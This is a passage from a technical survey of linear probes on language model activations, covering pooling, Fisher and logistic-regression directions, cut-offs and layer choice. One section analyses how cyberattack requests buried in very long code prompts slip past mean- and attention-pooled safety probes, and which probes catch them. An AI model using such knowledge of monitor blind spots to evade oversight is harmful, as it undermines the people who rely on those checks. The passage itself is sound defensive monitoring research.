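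Hazenoot and colleagues also tested whether a score can measure how much of a concept a text contains. They assembled paragraphs from known numbers of sentences with and without the concept, and the mean-pooled score tracked the number of sentences with the concept better than another method did. Mean pooling suits this purpose because a paragraph's score is roughly the average of its sentences' scores. The maximum would barely distinguish a paragraph with one relevant sentence from one with five.

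### Following a concept through a story

The same averaging becomes a problem when only a small part of a long text contains the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues use 32-sentence stories, 50 for each of four concepts, in which only the two transition sentences joining the three paragraphs express the concept. The team checked every sentence with the prompted classifier that had labelled the training data and kept only the stories that met this condition.

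They then scored each story word by word with two probes, one applied to the activation of the latest word and the other to the average of all activations up to that point. Averaged over the 50 ambition stories, the latest-word score at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B rises above 0.5 in each transition sentence and falls below it afterwards. The running-average score shows no such pattern.

Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose all sentences are equally long, and tokens score 3 on average in ambitious sentences and −1 in others. After the first transition, the text has one ambitious sentence and ten others, so the running average is (3 − 10)/11 = −0.64. After the second, it is (6 − 20)/22, again −0.64. Tokens in ambitious sentences would need to score above 10 on average to make the running average positive.

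The latest-word score works for tracking because it drops quickly once the ambitious sentence is over, but this also makes it a poor score for the whole text. By the last word of a story, ten sentences have passed since the second transition, so last-token pooling would classify the story as containing no ambition. Getting the right answer from the word-by-word scores takes a rule such as the maximum of rolling means.

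### Attacks hidden in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem at a much larger scale. They trained probes to detect cyberattack requests on prompts of under 10,000 tokens, then tested them on requests placed before, after or in the middle of whole code repositories. Their harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error over all tests |
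|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The linear probe with mean pooling missed nearly every attack, as expected. Attention pooling was meant to pick out the relevant tokens, but its weights always add up to 1, so every irrelevant token takes some weight from the relevant ones. Suppose a harmful request is 100 tokens long. For the request to get half the weight in a 1,000-token prompt, each of its tokens needs 9 times the weight of each token outside it, so q·h must be higher by ln 9 ≈ 2.2. In a 900,000-token prompt, the factor is about 9,000 and the difference must be about 9.1. Training on short prompts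 does little to produce such a large difference.

MultiMax removes the competition between tokens. It has several heads, each with its own vector v_k, and adds up the highest score that each head finds anywhere in the text:

score = max over t of (v₁·yₜ) + … + max over t of (v_H·yₜ)

Here yₜ is the activation after a small neural network has transformed it, so this probe is nonlinear, like the attention probes in the table. Harmless code around the request can't lower the maximum, however much of it there is.

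But harmless code can raise the maximum score, because each additional token could trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the cut-off, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger the probe 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. MultiMax flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. Because Kramár and colleagues weight false alarms on ordinary traffic heavily, MultiMax has a higher overall error than the attention probe, even though the attention probe misses most long attacks.

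As a compromise, they selected a probe that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The weights are shared only among the tokens in a window, so long prompts don't dilute the signal, and a single odd token raises the score only if it outweighs its neighbours. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well, but its training cost 22 times as much, mainly because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

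The second row of the table shows that the linear probe's failure was mostly due to pooling. The direction is the one from the first row, trained with mean pooling. In use, the probe updates a moving average after each token,

Eₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 Eₜ₋₁

and takes the highest value it reaches. The share of missed attacks falls from 99% to under 2%. The price is a large number of false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

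### Difference of means and the Fisher discriminant

The simplest way to compute a direction is to subtract one average from the other. If μ₁ is the average activation of the positive texts and μ₀ that of the negative ones, the difference of means is

w = Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

Among all directions of the same length, the difference between the two classes' mean activations puts their average scores furthest apart. But it ignores how much the scores vary within each class, and a wide gap is of little use if they vary even more widely.

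The within-class covariance matrix Σ describes this variation. Its diagonal holds the variance of each activation entry among texts of the same class, and its other cells show which entries rise and fall together. For a direction w, the gap between the class averages is w·Δμ and the variance of the scores within a class is wᵀΣw. The Fisher discriminant is the direction that maximises

(w·Δμ)² / wᵀΣw

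Rescaling w doesn't change this ratio, so one can fix the gap at w·Δμ = 1 and look for the smallest variance. At the minimum, Σw must be proportional to Δμ, which gives

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

If the entries don't vary together, this just divides each entry of Δμ by that entry's variance.

An example with two entries shows how much this can matter. Let Δμ = (2, 1), with within-class variances of 4 and 0.25 and no covariance. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variance in both classes, the score of a random positive minus that of a random negative has mean w·Δμ and variance 2wᵀΣw. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

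AUROC = Φ(w·Δμ / √(2wᵀΣw))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Direction | w | Gap | Variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (2, 1) | 5 | 16.25 | 0.81 |
| Fisher discriminant | (0.5, 4) | 5 | 5 | 0.94 |
| First entry only | (1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0.76 |
| Second entry only | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

The first entry has a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The second has a gap of only 1, but its standard deviation is 0.5, so it separates the classes much better. The difference of means still gives the first entry twice the weight of the second, so the first entry contributes 16 of the score's 16.25 units of variance. The resulting score separates the classes less well than the second entry alone. The Fisher discriminant gives the second entry eight times the weight of the first, which reduces the variance to 5 without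 narrowing the gap between the classes' mean scores.

When entries do vary together, the Fisher discriminant can also remove a nuisance feature's effect on the score. In the earlier example of a probe for ambition in two languages, ambition contributes (3, 0) to an activation and French contributes (1, 2). If half the texts in each class are in French, the activations in both classes vary along (1, 2). If there is little other variation, the Fisher discriminant is close to (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2), so French has little effect on the score. The difference of means is still (3, 0), which gives French texts higher scores.

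### When there are fewer examples than dimensions

The Fisher formula needs the inverse of Σ, and a probe's training set is usually too small for that. With 4,096 entries per activation, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct values. If there are fewer than 4,096 examples, the training activations don't vary along some directions, so Σ has no inverse.

The standard remedy is to add the same amount λ to every variance:

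w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, Σ hardly matters and w points along the difference of means. When λ is small, w approaches the Fisher discriminant if Σ has an inverse. If it doesn't, w approaches the part of Δμ along which the training examples in each class don't vary at all. Such a direction separates the training texts perfectly but may owe this to chance.

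Sadeghi and Becker computed 13 members of this family and the difference of means for truthfulness and sentiment. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry. This average was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B but 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B, so without the scaling, λ = 1 would give nearly the difference of means in Llama and almost no regularisation in Gemma.

The best directions were near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUROCs of 0.96–0.98 on held-out texts. The difference of means reached only 0.60–0.89. Its lowest scores were on Gemma, 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, because most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that don't carry the concept. The difference of means still worked well for steering (changing a model's behaviour).

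In the two-entry example, τ is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125, and setting λ = τ gives an AUROC of 0.87, below the Fisher discriminant's 0.94. The penalty has no benefit there because the example assumes that Σ is known exactly. With real data, the penalty keeps the probe from relying on variances that look small by chance.

These experiments computed the directions from about 2,900 answers or 1,000 reviews, so they don't show what works with 20 examples. Twenty examples give an estimate of Σ along at most 18 directions, so any correction for it is mostly guesswork. The difference of means needs only two averages, which makes it a reasonable first choice for a few dozen examples. Matched pairs also help, because whatever the two texts in a pair share cancels out of Δμ. But they don't reduce the variation among the texts the probe will score later, so the difference of means can still do badly on those.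 With hundreds of examples or more, a search over several values of λ around τ, using validation data to choose one, is worth trying.

### Logistic regression and its penalty

Logistic regression doesn't estimate Σ at all. With labels y = 1 for positive texts and y = −1 for negative ones, it searches for the w and b that minimise

ln(1 + e^(−y₁s₁)) + … + ln(1 + e^(−yₙsₙ)) + (λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_d²)

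where s₁ to sₙ are now the scores of the n training texts. A positive text with a score of 3 adds only 0.05 to the sum, while one with a score of −3 adds 3.05. Texts that the probe already classifies confidently and correctly therefore hardly affect the result, whereas in the difference of means every text in a class counts equally.

If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the Fisher discriminant. When activations have more entries than there are examples, some direction almost always separates the training texts perfectly. Making w longer then keeps lowering the first part of the formula, so there is no best solution without the penalty.

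The L2 penalty stops this growth and also affects the direction. As λ approaches zero, w approaches the direction that leaves the widest margin between the classes, which depends only on the few texts nearest the boundary. When λ is very large, all scores stay close together, the texts in each class count nearly equally, and w turns towards the difference of means. The penalty plays much the same role as λ in the Fisher family, and choosing it on validation data is just as important. Values of λ aren't comparable across programs, because some average the loss over examples and others set the inverse of λ.

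Bajwa and Poesio used λ = 10 and compared logistic regression with the difference of means on outside tests. Logistic regression did better for high stakes with mean pooling (0.774 against 0.737) but much worse for deception with last-token pooling (0.571 against 0.696). Its low deception score may be due to training replies that broke off mid-sentence, so that a probe fitted closely to their last token learned from an unusual position. For sycophancy, the difference of means with last-token pooling did best of all. These comparisons don't settle which method is better in general, especially since Bajwa and Poesio rescaled the activations only for logistic regression.

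### Standardising the activations

Standardising means subtracting each entry's average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, an L2 penalty falls more heavily on entries with small values, because they need larger weights to affect the score as much as equally informative entries with large values.

Standardising the activations gives the difference of means part of the effect of the Fisher discriminant. In the two-entry example with balanced classes, the total variances are 5 and 0.5, which are larger than the within-class variances because they include the gap between the classes. Taking the difference of means on standardised activations is equivalent to using weights of 2/5 = 0.4 and 1/0.5 = 2 on the original activations. Its AUROC is 0.94, the same as Fisher's to two decimal places. But standardising treats each entry separately, so it can't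 cancel a nuisance such as French that affects several entries together.

The averages and standard deviations must come from the training texts alone and stay fixed afterwards. Hazenoot and colleagues recomputed them within each training fold of their cross-validation so that no information leaked in from the test texts. After training, one can build the rescaling into the probe by dividing each weight by its entry's standard deviation and adjusting the constant, so the rescaling adds no computation when the probe is used.

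### Setting the cut-off

A monitor that flags conversations needs a cut-off, although AUROC doesn't depend on one. For logistic regression, a natural cut-off is s = 0, where the estimated probability is 0.5. The difference of means has no natural cut-off until you add a constant to the score, for example one that puts zero halfway between the two class averages. Either cut-off suits only data like the training set.

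The concept is usually much rarer in real use than in the training data. A probe trained on balanced classes assigns a probability of 95% to a text with s = 3. If only one text in a thousand has the concept and nothing else changes, the odds fall from e³ ≈ 20 to 20/999, and the true probability is about 2%.

The probabilities can also be wrong for other reasons. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly underestimated the stakes, and by different amounts on different datasets. To select uncertain cases to pass on to a language model, they therefore chose the conversations with scores nearest the median rather than nearest 0.5. This worked because half the conversations in their datasets were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, the median conversation is harmless and the probe may give it a very low probability of being high-stakes, so they advise against using this rule in a deployed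 system.

It's better to set the cut-off on separate validation texts, according to what errors cost. Kramár and colleagues did this with their weighted error. Their validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the quantity they minimised was

(50 × share of ordinary prompts flagged + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

Suppose one cut-off flags 1% of ordinary prompts and misses 5% of attacks, while a stricter one flags 0.2% and misses 12%. The weighted averages are 1.36% and 1.27%, so this rule selects the stricter cut-off even though it misses more than twice as many attacks.

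Another option is to fix the false-positive rate. For a rate of 1%, one scores many harmless texts and puts the cut-off just below the highest 1% of scores. With 10,000 harmless texts, the cut-off depends on the hundredth-highest score, which is fairly stable, but with only 100 it depends on the highest score and could easily be far off.

Choosing the cut-off on the test texts makes a method look better than it is. Hazenoot and colleagues measured this effect for a set of directions they had computed with a different algorithm. Choosing the cut-off on the test texts instead of the validation texts raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average and by 3.8 at most. It raised the F1 score, which combines the share of positives caught with the share of flags that are correct, by as much as 0.25.

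The validation texts should also be as long as the texts in real use, particularly if the pooling rule takes the maximum token score. A cut-off that flags 1% of harmless short messages will flag a larger share of harmless long ones, because each has more tokens that could score above the cut-off.

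## How a concept's signal changes from layer to layer

In a 32-layer model, every token has 33 vectors that a probe could read: the lookup vector and the activation after each layer. To compare them, researchers keep the texts, labels and pooling rule the same, train a separate probe on each layer and plot the test scores against depth. The curve shows how well a newly trained linear probe can do at each depth. Because each probe has its own weights, a flat curve doesn't mean that the probes all use the same direction.

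### The early rise

Probe accuracy usually rises steeply over the first layers and levels off by the middle of the model. The table shows Abdelwahab and colleagues' results for the last token in Llama-3-8B, where accuracy starts at about 50% on the lookup vector.

| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 81% | 91% | 92% |
| Investigation | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| Democracy | 79% | 96% | 95% |
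| Envy | 84% | 95% | 94% |

Well over half of the total rise comes from the first layer. Averaging the lookup vectors gives 87% for ambition, so a first layer that did little more than gather earlier words into the last token could produce most of this jump. The further rise of 7 to 17 points by layer 15 is better evidence that the model computes something about the text beyond gathering its words.

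Part of that later rise may come from how the probes were fitted. The layer-1 probe for democracy reached 79% accuracy when it used all 4,096 numbers in each activation, but 88% when the researchers first compressed each activation to 80 numbers. The compression was linear, so the full probe could have computed the same scores as the small one, and its lower accuracy must come from how training set its weights. Low accuracy at a layer can therefore result from a badly fitted probe as well as from missing information.

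Some accuracy curves also fall in the later layers. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026), from the University of Manchester, used human ratings of concreteness to build four comparisons for models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In one comparison, probes separated very abstract items from very concrete ones well, even in shallow layers. The other three required finer distinctions within the abstract end, the middle or the concrete end of the scale. Of these, the middle was easiest and the abstract end hardest. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and then declined.

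*Exploring Concept Depth* (2025) suggests that models typically acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers, based on factual, emotional and inferential tasks. This doesn't establish that each concept has its own depth, because probes for harder distinctions tend to be less accurate at every layer. They would therefore reach any fixed accuracy threshold in a later layer than probes for easier distinctions, even if accuracy rose over the same layers for both.

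The results from the Toronto stories don't support a fixed order either. For each of four concepts, the team looked for the layer whose probe best separated the two transition sentences from the rest of the story. The best layer for "investigation" was the latest of the four in Llama-3-8B (layer 31 of 32) but the earliest in Gemma-2-2B (layer 6 of 26).

### The plateau in the middle and late layers

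Sadeghi and Becker repeated their probing experiments at ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They probed for truthfulness, sentiment and "unknown", which means that none of the model's six attempts at a trivia question was correct. The "unknown" probe reads the end of the prompt, before the model has answered. The table gives the AUROC at six of the ten depths, with each depth written as a fraction of the model's layers.

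| Concept | Model | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.886 | 0.931 | 0.958 | 0.959 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.874 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.966 | 0.955 | 0.945 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.821 | 0.894 | 0.947 | 0.971 | 0.953 | 0.949 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.964 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.880 | 0.920 | 0.960 | 0.967 | 0.957 | 0.955 |
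| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.831 | 0.922 | 0.975 | 0.977 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| Unknown | Llama | 0.782 | 0.888 | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Unknown | Qwen | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.941 | 0.943 |
| Unknown | Gemma | 0.650 | 0.885 | 0.929 | 0.937 | 0.925 | 0.915 |

Sadeghi and Becker report that from three-eighths of the depth upward, the AUROC for a given model and concept varies by at most 0.04, though the largest spread in the figures they list is 0.028. At one-eighth of the depth, scores range from 0.650 to 0.915. So for these concepts, avoiding the early layers matters much more than choosing among the later ones.

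The plateau slopes down slightly. In Llama, the truthfulness probe's score drops from 0.960 at its best layer to 0.937 seven-eighths of the way through the model, so it ranks about 6% of pairs wrongly instead of 4%. The sweep stops there, so it leaves out the last few layers. A common explanation for late declines is that these layers prepare the next token, which may have little to do with the concept. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), truth probes also did best at intermediate layers, and their performance fell more in the later layers of base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in those of chat models.

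### Information carried forward

A probe can be highly accurate at layer 28 even if the model computed the concept at an earlier layer. The residual stream is a running sum, so what an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Each layer's output adds its own amount to the score along a fixed direction w. Suppose layer 10 adds 3 for every ambitious text, and no other layer adds anything. The score is then 3 at every layer from 10 to 32, so probes at all 23 layers would detect ambition equally well.

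When a probe reads only the last token, its curve can rise later than the layer where the model first represents the concept. For example, the model might represent ambition at the word "aim" in layer 5, but attention might not copy that information to the full stop at the end until layer 12. The last-token curve would then jump at layer 12 because of the copying.

Steering experiments suggest that a concept can remain easy to detect at layers where steering it has little effect on the model's output. Sadeghi and Becker added the difference of means for truthfulness to Llama's activations and measured how far this raised the true answer above the best false one. On a log scale, the effect fell from 0.455 at layer 10 to 0.011 at layer 28, while the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.946 to 0.937. For sentiment, the steering effect stayed large in the late layers, perhaps because the test measured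 positive and negative words, which those layers are about to produce. The comparison between layers is approximate because the permitted side effect on unrelated text differed between them.

### The belief point

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, tried to find the layer where the model builds a concept rather than the layers that merely retain it. They average the probe's score over the positive texts at each layer and look for the largest increase from one layer to the next:

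belief point = the layer ℓ with the largest (mean positive score at ℓ − mean positive score at ℓ−1)

In practice, they also require the probe's accuracy at that layer to be within a few percentage points of its peak. They trained the probes on 4,000 examples per class and numbered the layers from 0.

| Concept | Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Accuracy there | Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | Accuracy there |
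|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 88.2% | 1 | 55.2% |
| Reasoning | 15 | 87.6% | 9 | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 80.1% | 15 | 63.0% |
| Toxicity | 22 | 90.0% | 14 | 90.9% |

The idea is sensible, because a rise is better evidence of where something happens than a high level is. But the measure has a serious weakness. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) points out that activations grow with depth, so their sizes aren't comparable between layers. Suppose positive texts score 4 on average and negative texts 2, with a standard deviation of 1. If the next layer makes every activation 1.5 times as large, the averages become 6 and 3 and the standard deviation becomes 1.5. The positive score has risen by 2, but the probe separates the classes exactly as well as before. Some of the late belief points may reflect this growth more than the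 concept.

Probes also detect toxicity from early layers in both models, long before the belief point. Palit and colleagues traced which parts of Gemma-2-2B raise the probe's score and found that two components in the first layer carried most of the signal. One responds to slurs and strong swearwords, and the other to insults about someone's intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model constructs toxicity at layer 22. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, probe accuracy is only 55%, so there is hardly any signal to locate in a particular layer.

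In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measures the separation at each layer as the distance between the two class averages divided by the typical spread within a class. Dividing by the spread keeps the measure the same if all activations grow by the same factor.

### Directions turn with depth

The direction that separates the classes also changes from layer to layer. The standard way to compare two directions u and v is their cosine similarity,

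cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. Suppose that at an early layer the class averages differ by (2, 0). A later layer then adds an output that differs by (0, 3) between the classes, so the total difference becomes (2, 3). The cosine between the old and new directions is 4 / (2 × √13) ≈ 0.55, an angle of 56°. The later layer has erased nothing. It has added more evidence of the concept along another direction.

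Henry measured how far a concept's direction turns across layers for 17 concepts in 29 base models, or 493 combinations. For each combination, Henry computed the difference of means at every layer from about 250 contrastive pairs of texts. Henry then cut the model's depth into segments at the low points of the separation curve, so that each segment contains one peak, and took the cosine between the directions at the segment's first and last layers. The mean cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73°, and the cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the 493 cases.

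Estimates from a few hundred texts would differ somewhat even if the direction were the same at every layer. To measure this variation, Henry split the text pairs in half and computed the direction on each half at the same layer. Across seven models, the two directions had an average cosine of 0.970. Henry calls this the noise floor, although it works as a ceiling, because a direction that didn't change between layers should score about 0.97. The measured cosine of 0.285 between the first and last directions is far below that, but well above the average absolute cosine of about 0.01 for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so the first and last directions still have something in common.

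The gap between 0.285 and 0.970 is somewhat exaggerated, because Henry measured the noise at the peak of the separation curve, where the direction is easiest to estimate. Estimates at the start of a segment are probably noisier. In another model, Gemma-2-2B, the noise floor was only 0.760. The average also depends on where the cuts between segments fall, since the direction can turn further over a longer segment. Henry also ignores the sign of the cosine, so a complete reversal would count as no turning.

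This is the work of one independent researcher. Version 2, from August 2026, keeps the main finding but withdraws more than a dozen claims from version 1 or the drafts in between. One was that a concept's direction, once settled, stays stable through the rest of the model. Henry had only compared the direction at the end of each segment with the direction one layer later, and the average cosine between them was 0.828. Version 2 also corrects the data for one concept, in which about 72% of the pairs had their labels swapped. The mean cosine itself rose from 0.233 to 0.285 when Henry made the averaging consistent.

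*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) also found that concept directions turn from layer to layer, in a study of mathematical concepts in four models. A concept's vectors in neighbouring layers had cosine similarities of 0.88–0.90, and the similarity faded over about 10 or 11 layers. Pseudo-concepts, included as a control, turned by the same amount, so the turning seems to be a property of the residual stream rather than of each concept. The concepts' similarities to one another hardly changed from layer to layer.

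Much of the drift is a single transformation that all the concepts share. The researchers fitted a linear map between layers on three-quarters of the concepts and used it to predict the directions of the rest. For layers four apart, the predicted directions had cosines of 0.79–0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.58–0.79 when the researchers assumed no change. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that directions related to risk-taking also turned with depth, while the relations between them within a layer persisted. This helps explain how accuracy can stay flat while directions turn. If a layer rotates everything together, the classes remain just as far apart, and a probe newly trained on that layer can still separate them.

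### Moving a probe to another layer

A probe fitted at one layer can't be assumed to work at another. In the earlier example, the classes' average scores on the old probe, w = (1, 0), still differ by 2 at the later layer. How well the probe separates the classes depends on how much else the model has written along that direction. If the scores within each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is 0.92. If later layers add unrelated material that raises the standard deviation to 4, the AUROC falls to 0.64. A new probe that reads the second entry, with a gap of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, gets 0.92 again. The accuracy curve would therefore show no change between the two layers, even though the old probe separates the classes poorly at the later one.

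*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested such transfers directly, with probes that predict how strongly a model prefers one option to another. Directions from layers 2–17 were nearly perpendicular to those from layers 29–59, and probes trained in one group of layers predicted poorly in the other. Within the later group, the cosine similarity between directions was at least 0.5, and from layer 26 upward, a probe trained at one layer predicted well at the others. Moving a probe a few layers within the later half may therefore be safe, but these results cover only one kind of probe, and Henry's results suggest that directions change more between layers.

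The cosine alone is a poor guide to whether a transfer will work. If two entries of an activation always rise and fall together, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but rank every text the same way. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found an example among truth probes for different kinds of statement. Most of their directions had cosines near zero, yet some transferred with an AUROC of 0.99 and others with only 0.60. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that a version of the cosine that takes the data into account predicts transfer much better:

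wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the new texts, including the differences between classes. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those texts. For a probe moved to a new layer, we can compute this correlation by scoring that layer's activations with both the moved probe and a probe trained there.

A probe moved to a new layer also keeps the cut-off that was set for the old one. If activations are 1.5 times as large at the new layer, a harmless text that scored 1.5, below the cut-off of 2, now scores 2.25 and triggers the probe. Anyone who changes the layer should therefore refit the weights and reset the cut-off. This takes little extra computation, since one run of the model over the training texts produces the activations for every layer.

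## Procedures for choosing a layer or combining several

Most linear probes use a single layer, and researchers have chosen that layer in at least five ways. Testing every layer is practical. Saving one pooled vector per text and layer for 10,000 texts on Llama-3-8B takes about 2.6 gigabytes. Choosing between layers with nearly the same score is harder.

### A fixed depth

The simplest rule is to pick a depth before seeing any results. Sadeghi and Becker did this for their main experiments and used activations from about 44% of the way up each model, at layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. This requires one probe fit and no validation data, and the choice of layer can't inflate the reported score.

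The fixed layer may be a bad one for the concept. Sadeghi and Becker checked this afterwards with their sweep over ten depths. Their fixed layer was the best of the ten in three of the nine combinations of model and concept, and in the other six its AUROC was 0.003 to 0.006 below the best.

Those are only three concepts, all easy to detect in most of the model's layers. Searches for the best layer have ended at quite different depths. Bajwa and Poesio list two earlier probes on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, one for deception at layer 22 of 80 and one for high stakes at layer 31 of 80. Their own searches on an 8-billion-parameter model ended between 38% and 63% of the way up. But when many layers score almost equally, the depth of the best one is weak evidence of how much worse a layer at 44% would have been.

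### The best layer on validation data

The most common rule is to fit a probe at every layer on the training texts, score each one on the validation texts and keep the layer with the highest accuracy. This lets the choice of layer depend on the concept, but it takes a lot of validation data to distinguish layers with similar accuracy. The Toronto ambition dataset has about 1,190 validation texts, so an accuracy of 91% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The last-token probes at layers 15 and 32 scored 91% and 92%, a difference barely larger than the standard error.

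Probes at different layers may also read different signals, which the highest score alone doesn't show. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. When the prompt asked for the last letter, probe accuracy at the end of the prompt peaked at two depths. The first peak was about 10% of the way through the layers and was similar in all the models. The second was in the later half of the layers and was much higher in larger models. They suggest that the early peak comes from attention copying the word's spelling to the next token. The late signal depends mostly on the question and may involve further computation. In small models, the highest-scoring layer was sometimes one of the first few, so it's worth looking at accuracy across all layers before choosing one.

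### The earliest of the best layers

Bajwa and Poesio chose their layers by cross-validation, which uses all the training texts for both fitting and testing instead of setting some aside. They divided the training pairs into five parts, computed the difference of means at each of 32 layers on four parts, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been the test set once, then averaged the AUROCs for each layer and chose the layer with the highest average, taking the earliest if there was a tie. This requires 160 fits, but each fit takes only two averages and a subtraction.

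The rule selected layer 12 for deception (AUROC 1.000), layer 20 for high stakes (0.949) and layer 19 for sycophancy (0.940). For deception, layer 13 also scored 1.000, and all layers from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996. Layer 12 therefore won by a tiny margin, on texts that nearly every layer in that range could classify. This is almost no evidence about which layer would do best on harder texts, and the deception probes did much worse on the Roleplaying test. Bajwa and Poesio also suggest that the detection layer moves later as a behaviour becomes more complex. The order of three layers is weak evidence for this, because the deception scores barely differ across layers 11 to 20.

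Preferring the earliest of the best-scoring layers only makes a difference when layers tie exactly, which rarely happens below a perfect score. A more useful rule is to choose the earliest layer whose score is within one standard error of the best, which treats layers as tied when the data can't separate them. An early layer also saves computation if the probe screens prompts before the model answers. A probe at layer 12 of 32 can stop a request after a little over a third of the model's computation.

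Another weakness is that Bajwa and Poesio selected layers with one kind of probe (difference of means with mean pooling) and then used those layers for five kinds. They acknowledge a mild bias towards the difference of means. The pooling rule may matter more, since last-token probes did best for sycophancy and could have peaked at another layer. It's safer to run the search with the same pooling rule and classifier as the final probe.

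### The layer of steepest rise

One could instead take the layer where the score increases most. Palit and colleagues use a rule of this kind to choose the layer, which they call the "belief point", where they start tracing which parts of the model produce a probe's score. They don't propose it for detection, and it would be a poor choice for that. It needs a probe at every layer, so it takes as much work as picking the best layer, and the layer it picks can be far below the one where the score levels off. For all four Toronto concepts, it would pick layer 1. The belief point for truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B was also layer 1, where the probe barely beat chance.

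### The layer after the direction settles

Henry observes that a concept's direction rotates with depth, and argues for reading the concept after the rotation has finished. Henry divides the model into segments that each contain one peak of the separation curve. The procedure takes the difference of means at a segment's last layer and applies it at the next layer, which Henry calls the handoff layer.

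This requires no classifier training, but it gives an average of 2.2 handoff layers per concept and model instead of one. The last segment always runs to the end of the model and has no next layer, so its handoff layer is the final layer. These final-layer cases make up 45% of all handoff layers. The procedure also doesn't check that the direction has stopped turning. Earlier versions of the paper described a threshold on how fast the direction turns, but the code never used one.

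To test the rule, Henry removed the concept from the activations and measured how much separation between the classes was left at the final layer. With u as the concept direction, scaled to length 1, the removal is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

For example, removing the direction u = (1, 0) from the activation h = (2, −1) leaves (0, −1). One choice of layers is better than another if removing the direction at those layers leaves less separation at the end. Henry first compared the handoff layers with the peaks of the same segments, then ran two controls with layers of similar depth.

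| Handoff layers compared with | Combinations of model and concept | Handoff layers did better |
|---|---|---|
| The peak of each segment | 493 | 69.2% |
| One layer, matched in depth to the first handoff layer | 382 | 94.5% |
| One depth-matched layer for each handoff layer | 493 | 53.3% |

The first comparison favours the handoff layers because they are never earlier than the peaks, and removing a concept later leaves fewer layers to rebuild it before the final measurement. The second comparison was meant to correct for depth but increased the bias. It removed the concept at an average of 2.57 handoff layers but at only one control layer, near the shallowest handoff layer. When Henry gave each handoff layer its own control, the advantage disappeared. The 53.3% is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456), and the handoff layers did better on most concepts in only 16 of 29 models.

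The matched control is also a weak test of whether settling matters. Henry chose the available layer closest in depth, which would normally be next to the handoff layer. Neighbouring layers have similar directions, so a near tie would be likely even if settling mattered. The result therefore shows that the exact boundary is unimportant. It can't show that reading a concept while its direction is still turning is harmless, but it leaves the rule without good evidence in its favour. In another test, on 13 models, the handoff layers beat randomly placed layers in 169 of 221 combinations. That test didn't control for depth, and the handoff layers lost on most concepts in three of the models.

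All these comparisons measure removal, and removal results can differ from detection results. Henry cites a test on Gemma-2-2B in which removing a concept's direction left a probe's AUROC almost unchanged (0.948 before, 0.95 after). In a case like that, the removal test can't rank layers for a detector.

The handoff rule is useful only as a reason to include late layers in the search. Henry reports that most concepts settle in the last 15–30% of the model. Most of the curves in Sadeghi and Becker's sweep slope down slightly by that depth, so applying the rule without checking other layers might lose a little accuracy.

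### The bias from reporting the best layer

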